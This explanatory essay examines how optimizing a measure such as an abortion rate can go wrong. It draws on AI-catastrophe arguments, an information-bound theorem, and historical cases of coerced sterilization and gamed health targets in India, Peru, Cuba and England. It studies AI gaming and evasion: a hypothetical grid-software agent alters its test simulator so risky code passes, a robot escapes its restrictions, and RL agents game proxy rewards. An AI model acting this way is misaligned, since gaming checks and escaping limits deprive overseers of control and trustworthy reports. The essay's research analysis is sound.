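3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also resist, which could give the agent a reason to kill them first.
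4. Restrictions on what the agent may do will fail if it is powerful enough, because the world offers many ways around them.

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the premise about restrictions with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that the order doesn't apply to, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its makers didn't know was possible.

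Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to test the argument, such as an environment that an agent can take apart and outcomes that represent human extinction. A boat-racing video game would be inadequate because crashing the boat does not represent human extinction. Each requirement makes a model harder to solve, so they suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to settle the question. Experiments are not an easy alternative, because they might require building the dangerous system.

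The argument does not need most of its premises in the case of the abortion rate. A planner that ends conception causes human extinction within a little over a century, even if it takes nothing apart for resources. The premise about resources explains why such a planner might keep acting after the rate reached zero. If it aimed to be as certain as possible that the rate stayed there, more guards and laboratories would always help a little.

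The abortion ratio is a harder case for the hypothesis. A planner that needs the ratio to be defined needs pregnancies, so it has a reason to keep some women alive, though under terrible coercion. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that an extreme optimizer would keep only something that technically met its definition of a pregnant woman. That answer depends heavily on the premise about imperfect definitions. Whether or not it succeeds, an unwanted optimum can be monstrous without causing human extinction.

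The claim that disruption would lead to extinction also needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places under different conditions, and that some might adapt even to a global disaster. An argument that extinction would follow must therefore explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They add that research can show that specification errors happen without establishing any probability of extinction.

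### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of the practical claim for a simplified world. Its theorem gives a minimum amount of information that designers must supply for a very capable agent to avoid doing badly by the designers' standards; it is not about extinction.

In the model, an agent chooses a policy and the environment produces an outcome. The *true reward* is a function that assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1 for how good the designers think it is. They can't write this function down, so they give the agent a *proxy reward* for scoring outcomes instead. The agent knows exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers fix the proxy in advance, without knowing which environment the agent will face. Marklund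 and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist* because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

*Mutual information*, in bits, measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the agent builds the proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designers, the message must have at least as many bits as the mutual information. The message could be computer code or a record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Each choice between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit.

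The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward available from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. A robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from a capable agent that pursues a goal chosen with no such information. That agent would be very good at rearranging the world to serve an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be much higher.

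They then set a safety threshold between the two and call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below it. If the threshold is at its highest permitted level, "catastrophic" includes performance only slightly worse than a useless agent's.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a disastrous blackout. Designers could patch this failure once they knew of it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that no particular bad outcome is inevitable, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

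The main theorem has three conditions.

1. The agent's average true reward is at or above the safety threshold.
2. The true rewards are statistically independent of what the agent can bring about in its environment.
3. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

Write *t* for the threshold and *b* for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The primordial value must be at least zero, and *t* must be at least *b*. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. Let *a* be the largest such average for any outcome. Then:

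> bits of information ≥ (1 ÷ *a*) × *D*
>
> *D* = *t* × log₂(*t* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *t*) × log₂((1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *b*))

If the designers supply fewer bits than this and the second and third conditions hold, the agent's performance is catastrophic in the defined sense.

A special case in the paper shows where the formula comes from.

1. Sort all outcomes at random into 1 ÷ *a* groups. In any given environment the agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, and the designers don't know which.
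2. Whichever group it is, the agent will pick the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward.
3. To do well on average, the proxy must therefore rank a good outcome first in enough of the groups.
4. Because rewards are independent, information about one group is no help with another. Each group costs about *D* bits, and the costs add up.

The designers need a good first choice and a huge number of backups, in case the earlier choices turn out to be impossible.

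Suppose *t* is 0.5, *b* is 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. If people supplied all of it by choosing between two options, at ten seconds a choice, they would need at least 11 million hours. That would be very expensive, but a large company or a government could pay for it.

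Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes to choose from. But *D* depends on how rare good outcomes are, and an outcome with a long description may still be one of many good ones. For *D* to reach a terabyte with *t* at 0.5, *b* would have to be a decimal with nearly five trillion zeros right after the point. Good outcomes may be that rare when an outcome includes every entry in every log, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

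The condition that rewards are independent is the least realistic. Under it, an agent that learns how bad it is to sterilize everyone in March learns nothing about how bad it is to do so in April. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The same formula holds, except that *a* is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cluster.

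They argue that clustering may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But if a cluster contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 99.995 percent of the time, and the minimum falls from 4 billion bits to 4.

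Much therefore depends on whether designers can describe a broad range of good outcomes that a capable agent can nearly always reach. "Everyone can have children if they choose, and few women become pregnant without wanting to" may be part of such a description. If the minimum length is small, the theorem no longer rules out a short specification, but it doesn't prove that one is safe either.

The condition that values are independent of what is attainable is also questionable. People formed many of their preferences in the world they live in and have shaped that world to suit those preferences, so an agent could learn something about their wishes by observing it. Marklund and colleagues mention such learning as a possible remedy, along with letting designers correct the proxy as they watch the agent work. The theorem covers neither, because it assumes a proxy fixed at the start. Kovarik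 and colleagues warn that correction may not solve the problem, because an agent that people keep correcting may in effect be maximizing their approval over the long run.

The paper also proves a more hopeful theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent in this theorem raises its expected proxy reward but is penalized for departing from a baseline, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A parameter sets the optimization pressure. For any positive number of bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the baseline policies differ in their true results.

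So even a crude preference for fewer unintended pregnancies could improve a ministry's choice among ordinary policies, provided the planner doesn't pursue it too aggressively. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

### How fragile value is

The practical claim would be much more alarming if every small error in a specification ruined the result. Yudkowsky has defended something close to this under the name *fragility of value*. In his examples, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), losing a single value leaves almost nothing worth having. A future without boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever, and a future without consciousness might contain busy, successful beings that feel nothing.

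Carlsmith reports an objection by Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, that examples such as removing consciousness from a list of values are very particular ways of being slightly different. That removal is a small edit to the text, but it enormously changes which outcomes would satisfy the list. Other small edits may matter little.

A short calculation supports her. Suppose the proxy reward of every outcome is within *d* of its true reward. The outcome with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward at most 2*d* below that of the best outcome, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most *d* and underrate the second by at most *d*. This limit holds however hard the planner optimizes. A slightly wrong specification is therefore dangerous only if it is badly wrong about some outcome the planner can reach.

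In the earlier example of a ministry with 100 units of effort, leaving out women's freedom to have children reduced utility to 10, when the best possible was about 14.14. By contrast, a planner that counts both aims but gives preventing abortions 10 percent too much weight gets about 14.13, and one that gives it double the proper weight still gets 13.4.

The usual argument for fragility applies extremal Goodhart to a specification that is only slightly wrong. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but not airtight, because its defenders need to explain when and why the specification stops matching people's values. If the two no longer matched at all, the best-scoring outcome would be no better than a random one.

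He also applies the argument to people, whose values differ. If every difference were fatal under extreme optimization, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a machine that turned everything into paperclips. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of perfect experiences in simulated worlds, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. Classical and negative utilitarians agree on much in ordinary life, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty universe.

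This could mean that nobody is safe with unlimited power, or that the argument for fragility proves too much. Carlsmith thinks very many people would use such power to produce something far better than paperclips. If so, value can survive some differences, and the task is to find out which. For the abortion target, leaving out consent is clearly fatal, but a moderate error in weighing the side effects of contraception probably isn't.

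### Rules about means

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only to objectives that score outcomes. A ministry could instead restrict what the planner may do. *Deontological* theories in ethics work partly like this, since they hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues on probabilistic grounds for giving AI systems absolute prohibitions on a few extremely harmful acts. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would really want a system to kill millions of innocents, and a 1 percent chance that the system has goals that wrongly favor doing so. If the system then decides to kill them, it is about 10,000 times as likely to be wrong as right (0.01 ÷ 0.000001), so a ban would almost never prevent anything people wanted.

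Absolute rules are hard to apply to risk. Forbidding only acts that are certain to kill is far too lax, but forbidding any risk of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of a violation by its probability and rounding the result. If the planner rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death, a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. The same risk of killing a million people is 100 expected deaths, which no benefit can justify. To stop a system from splitting one killing into many tiny risks, Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the risks accumulate.

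Rules about means still need careful wording. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. In the abortion example, a ban on killing would not stop the planner from ending conception, and a ban on surgery without consent would still allow it to put the drug in the water supply. Barrington's rules would help prevent the worst acts people can already name, but any gap in their wording would leave the nearest unblocked route open.

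D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, objects that following moral rules is different from being safe. A rude chatbot is safe but not moral if only a few researchers can use it and its rudeness doesn't bother them. A system could also follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger humanity. D'Alessandro argues that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe.

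The paper discusses antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and a rule about means could lead a system to that view. Many people accept that it is wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Every child will suffer some serious harm, and no child has agreed to be born. A system that took the rule literally might conclude that it should help nobody to have children, or even that it should stop people from having them, which would lead it to the plan that ends conception.

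When morality and safety conflict over catastrophic harm, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. People should also doubt whether a system that recommends extinction has the right moral principles. His criticism applies mainly to systems that use a moral theory to judge almost everything they do, and he doesn't claim that moral rules are useless. Barrington's proposal is narrower, since it bans a few acts for safety and leaves the system's other goals unchanged.

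A ministry can list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. *Value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to the subject, observes that a cook without common sense would need an endless list of things not to use in baking a cake, including squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. But a recipe is short because it lists what to use. A planner that could only set the budgets of twelve existing programs could not sterilize anyone unless one of the programs already did. With five possible budgets for each program, it would still have 244 million plans to compare.

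A planner limited to a list of methods can't discover any others. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about training systems to imitate human actions. People want very capable AI partly because it might do things that nobody knows how to do, such as cure cancer, and nobody can list the steps for those in advance. This limit may be acceptable for lowering the abortion rate, since contraception already exists and the ministry mostly needs to decide how to pay for it.

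## Government targets that were met in unwanted ways

Governments have set numerical targets for sterilizations, infant deaths and operations, and officials have sometimes met them in ways that harmed the people the policy was meant to help. The officials used whatever methods were available, often a threat or a misleading form, rather than searching through trillions of plans as an imaginary planner might.

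The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the pattern in the 1970s, in an essay on assessing social programs. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the greater the temptation to falsify it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A clinic may report the number honestly but treat its patients differently because of it. Campbell's own example was school tests, which he thought were a useful guide to achievement until raising the scores became the aim of teaching.

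Courts and journalists investigate targets that went badly wrong and rarely look at ones that worked, so the known failures are not a representative sample of targets. These cases can show how officials meet a target in an unwanted way, but not how often this happens.

### Preventing conception by force: India and Peru

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a national emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her government saw slower population growth as part of reducing poverty, and it set targets for the number of sterilizations. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe how the central government gave each state a quota based on its past results and allocated aid according to performance. States could withhold pay and promotions from their employees, including schoolteachers, until they underwent sterilization or brought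 in enough other people for the procedure. Citizens needed a sterilization certificate for housing, irrigation, ration cards and public health care.

Scroll.in quotes an order from Delhi that gave people with more than two children free medical care only if the husband or wife produced a certificate. Officials assumed that anyone without a ration card had more than two children. The city's health department had to supply 1,300 sterilizations in the last two weeks of April, and staff at one hospital looked for candidates among the patients queuing there.

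The figures below come from the Shah Commission, which the next government set up in 1977 to investigate abuses during the Emergency. India's Ministry of Home Affairs gave them in *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a written answer to a member of parliament.

| Place | Target, 1975–76 | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
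| Madhya Pradesh | 163,800 | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Haryana | 74,300 | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Delhi | 11,200 | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Kerala | 148,400 | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |

In 1976–77, 23 of the 29 Indian states and territories with a target exceeded it, and Delhi carried out nearly five times as many sterilizations as the government had asked for. A planner that only wanted to reach the target would have stopped once it was met. Officials had reasons to continue, since aid depended on performance and some district officers received gold medals. In practice, the target worked like an instruction to sterilize as many people as possible.

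The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people. The member of parliament had also asked whether government records distinguished voluntary sterilizations from forced ones. The ministry gave only totals, which counted both kinds alike, so its answer doesn't show how many of the 8.1 million sterilizations were forced.

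Historians' accounts differ on how far the central government ordered forced sterilization. According to a reference article from EBSCO, a research database company, the government never officially approved it, although its incentives often amounted to force. Singh and Vincent write that the government authorized and endorsed coercive measures. The two accounts agree on how the system worked, and officials who could lose their pay for missing a quota had reason to use force even without an explicit order.

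The sterilizations may not have served the government's goal of reducing births. Singh and Vincent compare fertility before and after 1976 in districts where the share of sterilized couples grew fastest during the campaign and in districts where it grew more slowly. They find no evidence that fertility fell in the districts with more coercion. This comparison would miss a fall that was equally large everywhere, but if millions of coerced operations had prevented many births, fertility should have fallen further in the districts with more operations. One possible reason is that sterilizing a man who already had all the children he wanted counted as much toward the quota as sterilizing a newlywed. Officials put particular pressure on households with two or three children.

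The same comparison suggests lasting harm. Murders rose by about 17 percent and reported rapes by about 33 percent in the high-coercion districts, relative to the others, and the differences lasted for decades. Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign caused humiliation and trauma, which later affected how men treated women. The government did not choose the districts at random, and a change in women's willingness to report rape could explain part of the rise in reported rapes. The murder figure is more convincing, because murder counts depend less on reporting and the two groups of districts showed no clear difference in trend beforehand.

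Indira Gandhi lost the election she called in 1977, and the forced sterilizations were a decisive reason, according to the EBSCO article. As recently as February 2020, an Indian state had an order that let it suspend the pay of health workers who missed a sterilization target. It withdrew the order that month after critics compared it to the Emergency.

Peru's program began in 1996, two years after 179 governments agreed at a conference in Cairo to base population policy on individual choice instead of demographic targets, as Barnes and Gribble (2024) recount in *Moving Beyond Fertility Targets*. Officially, the program followed this approach, since it offered contraception to people who wanted it and called its operations "voluntary surgical contraception". But one of its published targets was for every patient who gave birth or had an abortion in a health facility to start contraception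 before leaving.

The program's history is unusually well documented because of the death of Celia Ramos Durand, a 34-year-old mother of three daughters. She went to a village health post in June 1997 to have her teeth treated, and nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to be sterilized. She signed an authorization on July 1 and had the operation two days later at the health post, which lacked the equipment for an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died on July 22. According to Newsday (2026), the ruling on her case, *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), was the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' first on forced sterilization in Peru.

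The Inter-American Court of Human Rights quotes two documents that show how the targets became quotas for individual staff. An undated notice in the Huancavelica region required each health worker to recruit two or three sterilization patients a month, depending on their type of contract. It promised a prize to the health facility that achieved "the lowest cost and greatest benefit". An October 1997 memorandum to a health worker in Piura, the region where Ramos had died, demanded two patients that month and threatened to end the worker's contract for failing to find them.

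Both documents come from a 1999 report by a women's rights organization. The health ministry denied that any such quotas existed. It told Peru's ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state, that its targets were only estimates of unmet demand for planning and that staff faced no penalties. Health workers can easily come to treat such an estimate as an order, however. A subcommittee of Peru's congress later confirmed that there had been numerical targets and incentives across the country. The minister had also sent the president regular reports comparing the number of sterilizations with the planned figure. The court went further and found that the most senior levels of the state had organized and directed a policy of mass sterilization.

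Ramos signed a consent form, but the court ruled that her signature was not consent, because staff had pressured her and had not given her enough information. The form left out the risks, the alternatives, the permanence of the operation and her right to change her mind, according to *Ramos Durand et al. v. Peru* (2026), a fact sheet from the Global Justice Center, which submitted a brief in the case. The ombudsman examined 90 other sterilizations carried out after the program introduced an official consent form. Staff had used the current form in 19 of them and filled it in completely in 11.

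This is much the same failure as in the last row of the earlier table of targets, and the remedy is similar. The court has ordered Peru to adopt a single rule on informed consent and create a way for patients to complain when staff violate it.

The number of forced sterilizations in Peru is unknown. The program sterilized about 314,600 women and 24,600 men, but these totals include people who wanted the operation. By 2020 prosecutors had identified 1,715 women as probable victims. The true number is almost certainly higher, since most of the women under pressure were poor, rural or Indigenous, and many would have had trouble filing a complaint. A third of the 56 women the ombudsman interviewed said that staff had imposed the method on them, but he was investigating complaints, so this share does not apply to everyone in the program.

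In January 1998 the ombudsman also recommended changing the target so that every patient would leave the hospital fully informed about contraception, whether or not she had started using it. The ministry adopted a version of this in March and required two counseling sessions and a 72-hour wait before sterilization. In principle, the new target removed the incentive to pressure women into sterilization. But the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited Peru that November, heard that mass sterilizations, often forced, had continued.

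Santana Sánchez (2026), in *What Happens When Transitional Justice Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind?*, explains that the ruling still matters for prosecutions because the court classified forced sterilization as a gross human rights violation, so Peru cannot use a time limit or an amnesty to avoid investigating. Peruvian prosecutors had closed 2,074 complaints in 2009 on the ground that too much time had passed.

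### Removing or relabelling cases: infant mortality in Cuba

Cuba has long reported one of the lowest infant mortality rates in Latin America, and its government presents the figure as proof of its health system's success. The rate is the number of children who die before their first birthday per 1,000 live births. The anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld, who did fieldwork in Cuba in the 1990s, reported that superiors held doctors to statistical targets and that doctors could lose their jobs if infant deaths rose. Doctors under this pressure can lower the rate in two ways without saving a child.

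Doctors can lower the infant mortality rate by recording a baby who dies soon after birth as a fetus that died before birth, which removes both the birth and the death from the calculation. If a district has 1,000 live births and 6 infant deaths, and doctors relabel 2 of the deaths, the rate falls from 6 to about 4 per 1,000 live births.

Roberto Gonzalez looked for signs of this in a 2015 article in the journal *Cuban Studies*. Late fetal deaths and deaths in the first week of life have many of the same causes, so one should not be vastly more common than the other. Gonzalez found about six late fetal deaths for every first-week death in Cuba, compared with between one and three in the European countries he examined. With a European ratio, Cuba's infant mortality rate in 2004 would have been between about 7.5 and 11.2, compared with the official 5.8.

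Doctors can also press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. Hirschfeld reported such pressure when a scan showed a fetal abnormality. In a 2018 article in *Health Policy and Planning*, Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell calculated how much Cuban life expectancy would fall if 5 percent of abortions were coerced. The 5 percent was an assumption, and there is no reliable count of coerced abortions. If doctors did this to meet the target for infant deaths, the target raised the number of abortions, and a ministry told to minimize both would have conflicting targets.

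A large number of abortions after a serious diagnosis does not establish coercion, since women in many countries make that choice and abortion is legal and free in Cuba. These abortions could also explain part of the unusual ratio of late fetal deaths to first-week deaths. If most fetuses with fatal abnormalities are aborted early, fewer babies will die in their first week, while late fetal deaths from other causes continue. Even Gonzalez's highest estimate of Cuba's infant mortality is well below the Latin American average for the time, so Cuba's good record is probably largely real.

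Cuba's official rate also rose from 4.0 in 2018 to 7.5 in 2022, during a severe economic crisis. A government that invented its figures would probably not have published that rise, though individual doctors could still have relabelled some deaths.

Relabelling is the easier of the two practices to detect. An auditor can add late fetal deaths to deaths in the first week, a total that stays the same when a doctor moves a death from one category to the other. Pressured abortions don't show up in this total, and the records of them may be accurate, so an auditor would have to ask the women whether they were pressured.

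### Infant deaths averted by preventing births

Voluntary contraception also reduces infant deaths, because fewer infants are born. Few people would call this an abuse, but people disagree about how to count it. In 2014 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) published a plan to end preventable deaths of mothers and children by 2035. Its estimates of lives saved included the "demographic impact" of family planning, which a footnote defined as the projected reduction in deaths due to fewer unintended pregnancies.

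C-Fam's *How to improve maternal and child health initiatives* objects that the plan averts these infant deaths by preventing the infants from being conceived. C-Fam, an American advocacy group that opposes abortion, compares this to eliminating traffic deaths by forbidding people to drive. The roads would be no safer for anyone who did drive, and preventing a pregnancy likewise does nothing for a baby who is born. C-Fam adds that most of the infants never conceived would have survived, yet nobody counts the first days at school or marriages the plan also "averted".

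A hypothetical country illustrates the disagreement. It has 1,000,000 births and 50,000 infant deaths a year, a rate of 50 per 1,000. A contraception program then prevents 100,000 unintended births. If those infants would have faced the average risk, there are 5,000 fewer deaths because fewer infants are born, but the rate among the remaining 900,000 births is still 50. If the program also makes births safer and the rate falls to 48, deaths fall by another 1,800, this time because children survive who would otherwise have died.

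Researchers who model these effects have good reasons to include family planning. The strongest is that a woman who avoids an unwanted pregnancy also avoids the risk of dying from it, and she is alive to benefit. In a 2012 article in the *Lancet*, Saifuddin Ahmed and colleagues estimated that contraception prevented about 272,000 maternal deaths in 2008. If counts of maternal deaths averted included only women who become pregnant, as C-Fam wants, they would leave out the benefit to women who avoid pregnancy.

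Contraception also helps some infants survive by letting couples wait longer between children. John Cleland and colleagues reported in the same issue of the *Lancet* that in developing countries, a child born within two years of an older sibling is about 60 percent more likely to die in infancy. A model that ignored family planning would miss this effect and predict too many infant deaths, which could lead a health ministry to misjudge how many doctors and beds it will need.

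These reasons justify counting the 5,000 deaths, but not calling them infant lives saved, since no infant survived who would otherwise have died. The ministry in the example could report the 5,000 and the 1,800 separately. C-Fam also asks for separate indicators, although it is much less friendly to family planning than the modelers. If the two were combined, a planner maximizing infant "lives saved" would do best by preventing every birth.

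### Withholding a needed operation: caesarean rates in England

Caesarean sections carry risks for the mother and can complicate later pregnancies, so doctors should not perform them without a reason. In 1985 the World Health Organization stated that a rate above 10 to 15 percent was not justified in any region. Health services in England came to treat a low rate as a sign of good maternity care. A hospital can reduce its rate by refusing necessary operations as well as by avoiding unnecessary ones.

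The Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust, in the west of England, had a good reputation because of its unusually low caesarean rate. An independent review led by the midwife Donna Ockenden examined the care of 1,486 families, mostly between 2000 and 2019. Its final report, published in March 2022, found that 131 stillbirths, 70 deaths of newborns and 9 deaths of mothers might have been avoidable with better care. Medical Brief's *Final report on UK maternity scandal*, which relays the *Guardian*'s account, lists efforts to suppress caesarean rates among the reasons for the deaths and brain injuries. According to the *Economist*, one of a woman's twins died after she asked for a caesarean and a doctor replied that the hospital had the country's lowest rate and planned to keep it.

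The review is good evidence that some women needed a caesarean and did not get one in time, but weaker evidence about how many deaths the low caesarean rate caused. Staff also failed to monitor babies' heart rates properly and misused drugs in labor, and a single case often involved several failures. The reviewers knew how each birth had ended, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. The review also had no comparison group of similar hospitals with higher caesarean rates.

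The caesarean rate affected care through pride and professional belief. Many staff sincerely thought that a birth without surgery was better for the mother. The rate was not a target in the same sense as the Indian quotas, since no one threatened to dismiss a midwife whose patients had too many caesareans. Campbell's law still applies, because a number can distort a service even when nobody is paid or punished for it.

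A House of Commons committee recommended in 2021 that the health service stop judging hospitals by their total caesarean rates. In February 2022, shortly before the Shrewsbury report, NHS England, which runs the service, told hospitals to stop using total rates this way. It pointed them instead to the Robson classification, which sorts women into ten groups by factors such as previous caesareans and the baby's position. Hospitals can then compare their treatment of similar women and notice a dangerously low rate among women expecting twins, even when the rate among healthy first-time mothers is also low.

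Maternity scandals continued after the measure ended. Ockenden's *Ockenden review into maternity services at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) covers more than 2,500 family cases at another English trust. The Week's summary of the findings, *‘Abysmally inadequate’ maternity care laid bare in Nottingham*, reports that more than 500 mothers and babies might have avoided death or serious injury. It describes bullying, poor training and missed signs of distress, but mentions no caesarean target. Some women said staff had coerced them into inductions or other interventions, which is almost the opposite of what happened at Shrewsbury.

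A national investigation of maternity care published its final report a week later. NCT (2026), a British charity for parents, responded that the system was "slow to listen and learn" and that women had been asking for years to be heard. A hospital that ignores its patients can harm them whether or not it has a target to meet. The caesarean rate gave Shrewsbury another reason not to listen and made its results look like a success to outsiders.

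### A target that largely worked: hospital waiting times

In 2000 many patients in England were waiting more than a year for a planned operation. The government set a maximum wait and reduced it in steps, from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. It published ratings for every hospital, and managers of hospitals that failed could lose their jobs. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". It might seem likely to lead to the same kind of abuse as in India or Peru.

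Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*. Scotland had a similar health service and growing budgets but did not attach such strong penalties to its targets. Comparing the two countries therefore helped separate the effect of England's targets from that of the extra money, which a simple comparison of England before and after 2001 could not have done. The researchers found that waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, and they found no sign that English hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

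Emergency departments had a separate target, to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Many patients left just before the limit, which suggests staff were acting to meet it. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this pattern to estimate what would have happened without the target. They concluded that the target changed some treatment decisions but also reduced deaths within 30 days by about 14 percent among the patients it affected. This evidence is less direct than the comparison with Scotland, because the target applied throughout England and the researchers had to infer how long patients would otherwise have waited.

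Some hospitals cheated or caused harm in trying to meet waiting-time targets. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists under earlier targets, affecting about 6,000 patients. At Bristol Eye Hospital, the target covered the wait for a first appointment but not for follow-ups. The hospital met it by delaying follow-up appointments, and a parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 people had lost some of their sight as a result.

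Still, the main result was good, and several differences from the other cases may explain it. English patients wanted the operations they were waiting for, such as hip replacements, and benefited from having them sooner, whereas many of the people who counted toward the quotas in India and Peru had not wanted an operation at all. English patients could also complain to newspapers and members of parliament if a hospital dropped them from its list, while Indians who tried to resist during the Emergency risked prison.

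English hospitals could also meet the target honestly, because their fast-growing budgets let them treat more people. A manager with no money for extra surgeons has a stronger reason to alter the waiting list. Funding grew much more slowly after 2010, and since 2016 English hospitals, short of staff and operating rooms, have missed a later standard that most patients should start treatment within 18 weeks.

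But England also had a free press and well-funded hospitals during much of the period when Shrewsbury was keeping its caesarean rate low. The difference lies more in the measure. A shorter wait is better for almost every patient, so a lower average usually means that patients are better off. But a caesarean is right for some women and wrong for others, so the total rate cannot show whether the right women had one, and the abortion rate has the same problem.

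## What AI systems do with a measure and with plain words

Health workers in Peru knew that the sterilization program was officially voluntary, but at least one had a contract that depended on finding two patients a month. People who know a policy's purpose may still work toward its numerical target. Whether AI systems do the same depends partly on how their developers give them goals.

Developers can train a system to score well on a measure, or they can tell it in words what they want. A system trained only on the abortion rate has no other information about what the ministry wants. A system that reads the sentence "bring down the abortion rate" can use whatever it has learned about the people who say such things. Current AI assistants take instructions in words, but some of their habits come from training on scores.

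### Systems trained on a measure

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what people intended. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of the problem, describes a traffic controller that behaved much like the planner that ends conception.

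The controller worked in a simulation of cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and the controller set the acceleration of a few others. The designers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded the controller for a high average speed. Small neural networks slowed the highway traffic slightly and let their cars merge. Larger networks stopped their cars so that they never merged. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

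Invented numbers show why stopping on the ramp scores well. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the 19 slow to 27 meters per second and it travels at 25, for an average of 26.9. If it stops, the 19 travel at 30 and the average is 28.5. The stopped car lowers the average, but the extra speed of the other 19 raises it by more. The abortion rate is an even weaker target in this respect, since a woman the state has sterilized does not raise it at all.

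Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies across four simulations. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some used a different quantity for the same idea (such as speed instead of commuting time), and some measured only part of the area that mattered. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets, much as Louisiana's ban moved abortions out of the clinics that report them. With five of the nine proxies, larger neural networks did worse by the designers' standard, or "true reward".

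The other four proxies did no such harm as the networks grew. In the old video game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and earned more points. But some of the programs found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything. This is close to vacuous satisfaction, since the plane survives by never entering the game.

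Two of the five failures are debatable. In a pandemic simulation based on Austin, Texas, the program received test results each day and could tighten, loosen or keep the rules on social distancing. Its proxy counted health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules may provoke unrest while hospitals look quiet, but many health officials would call it a success.

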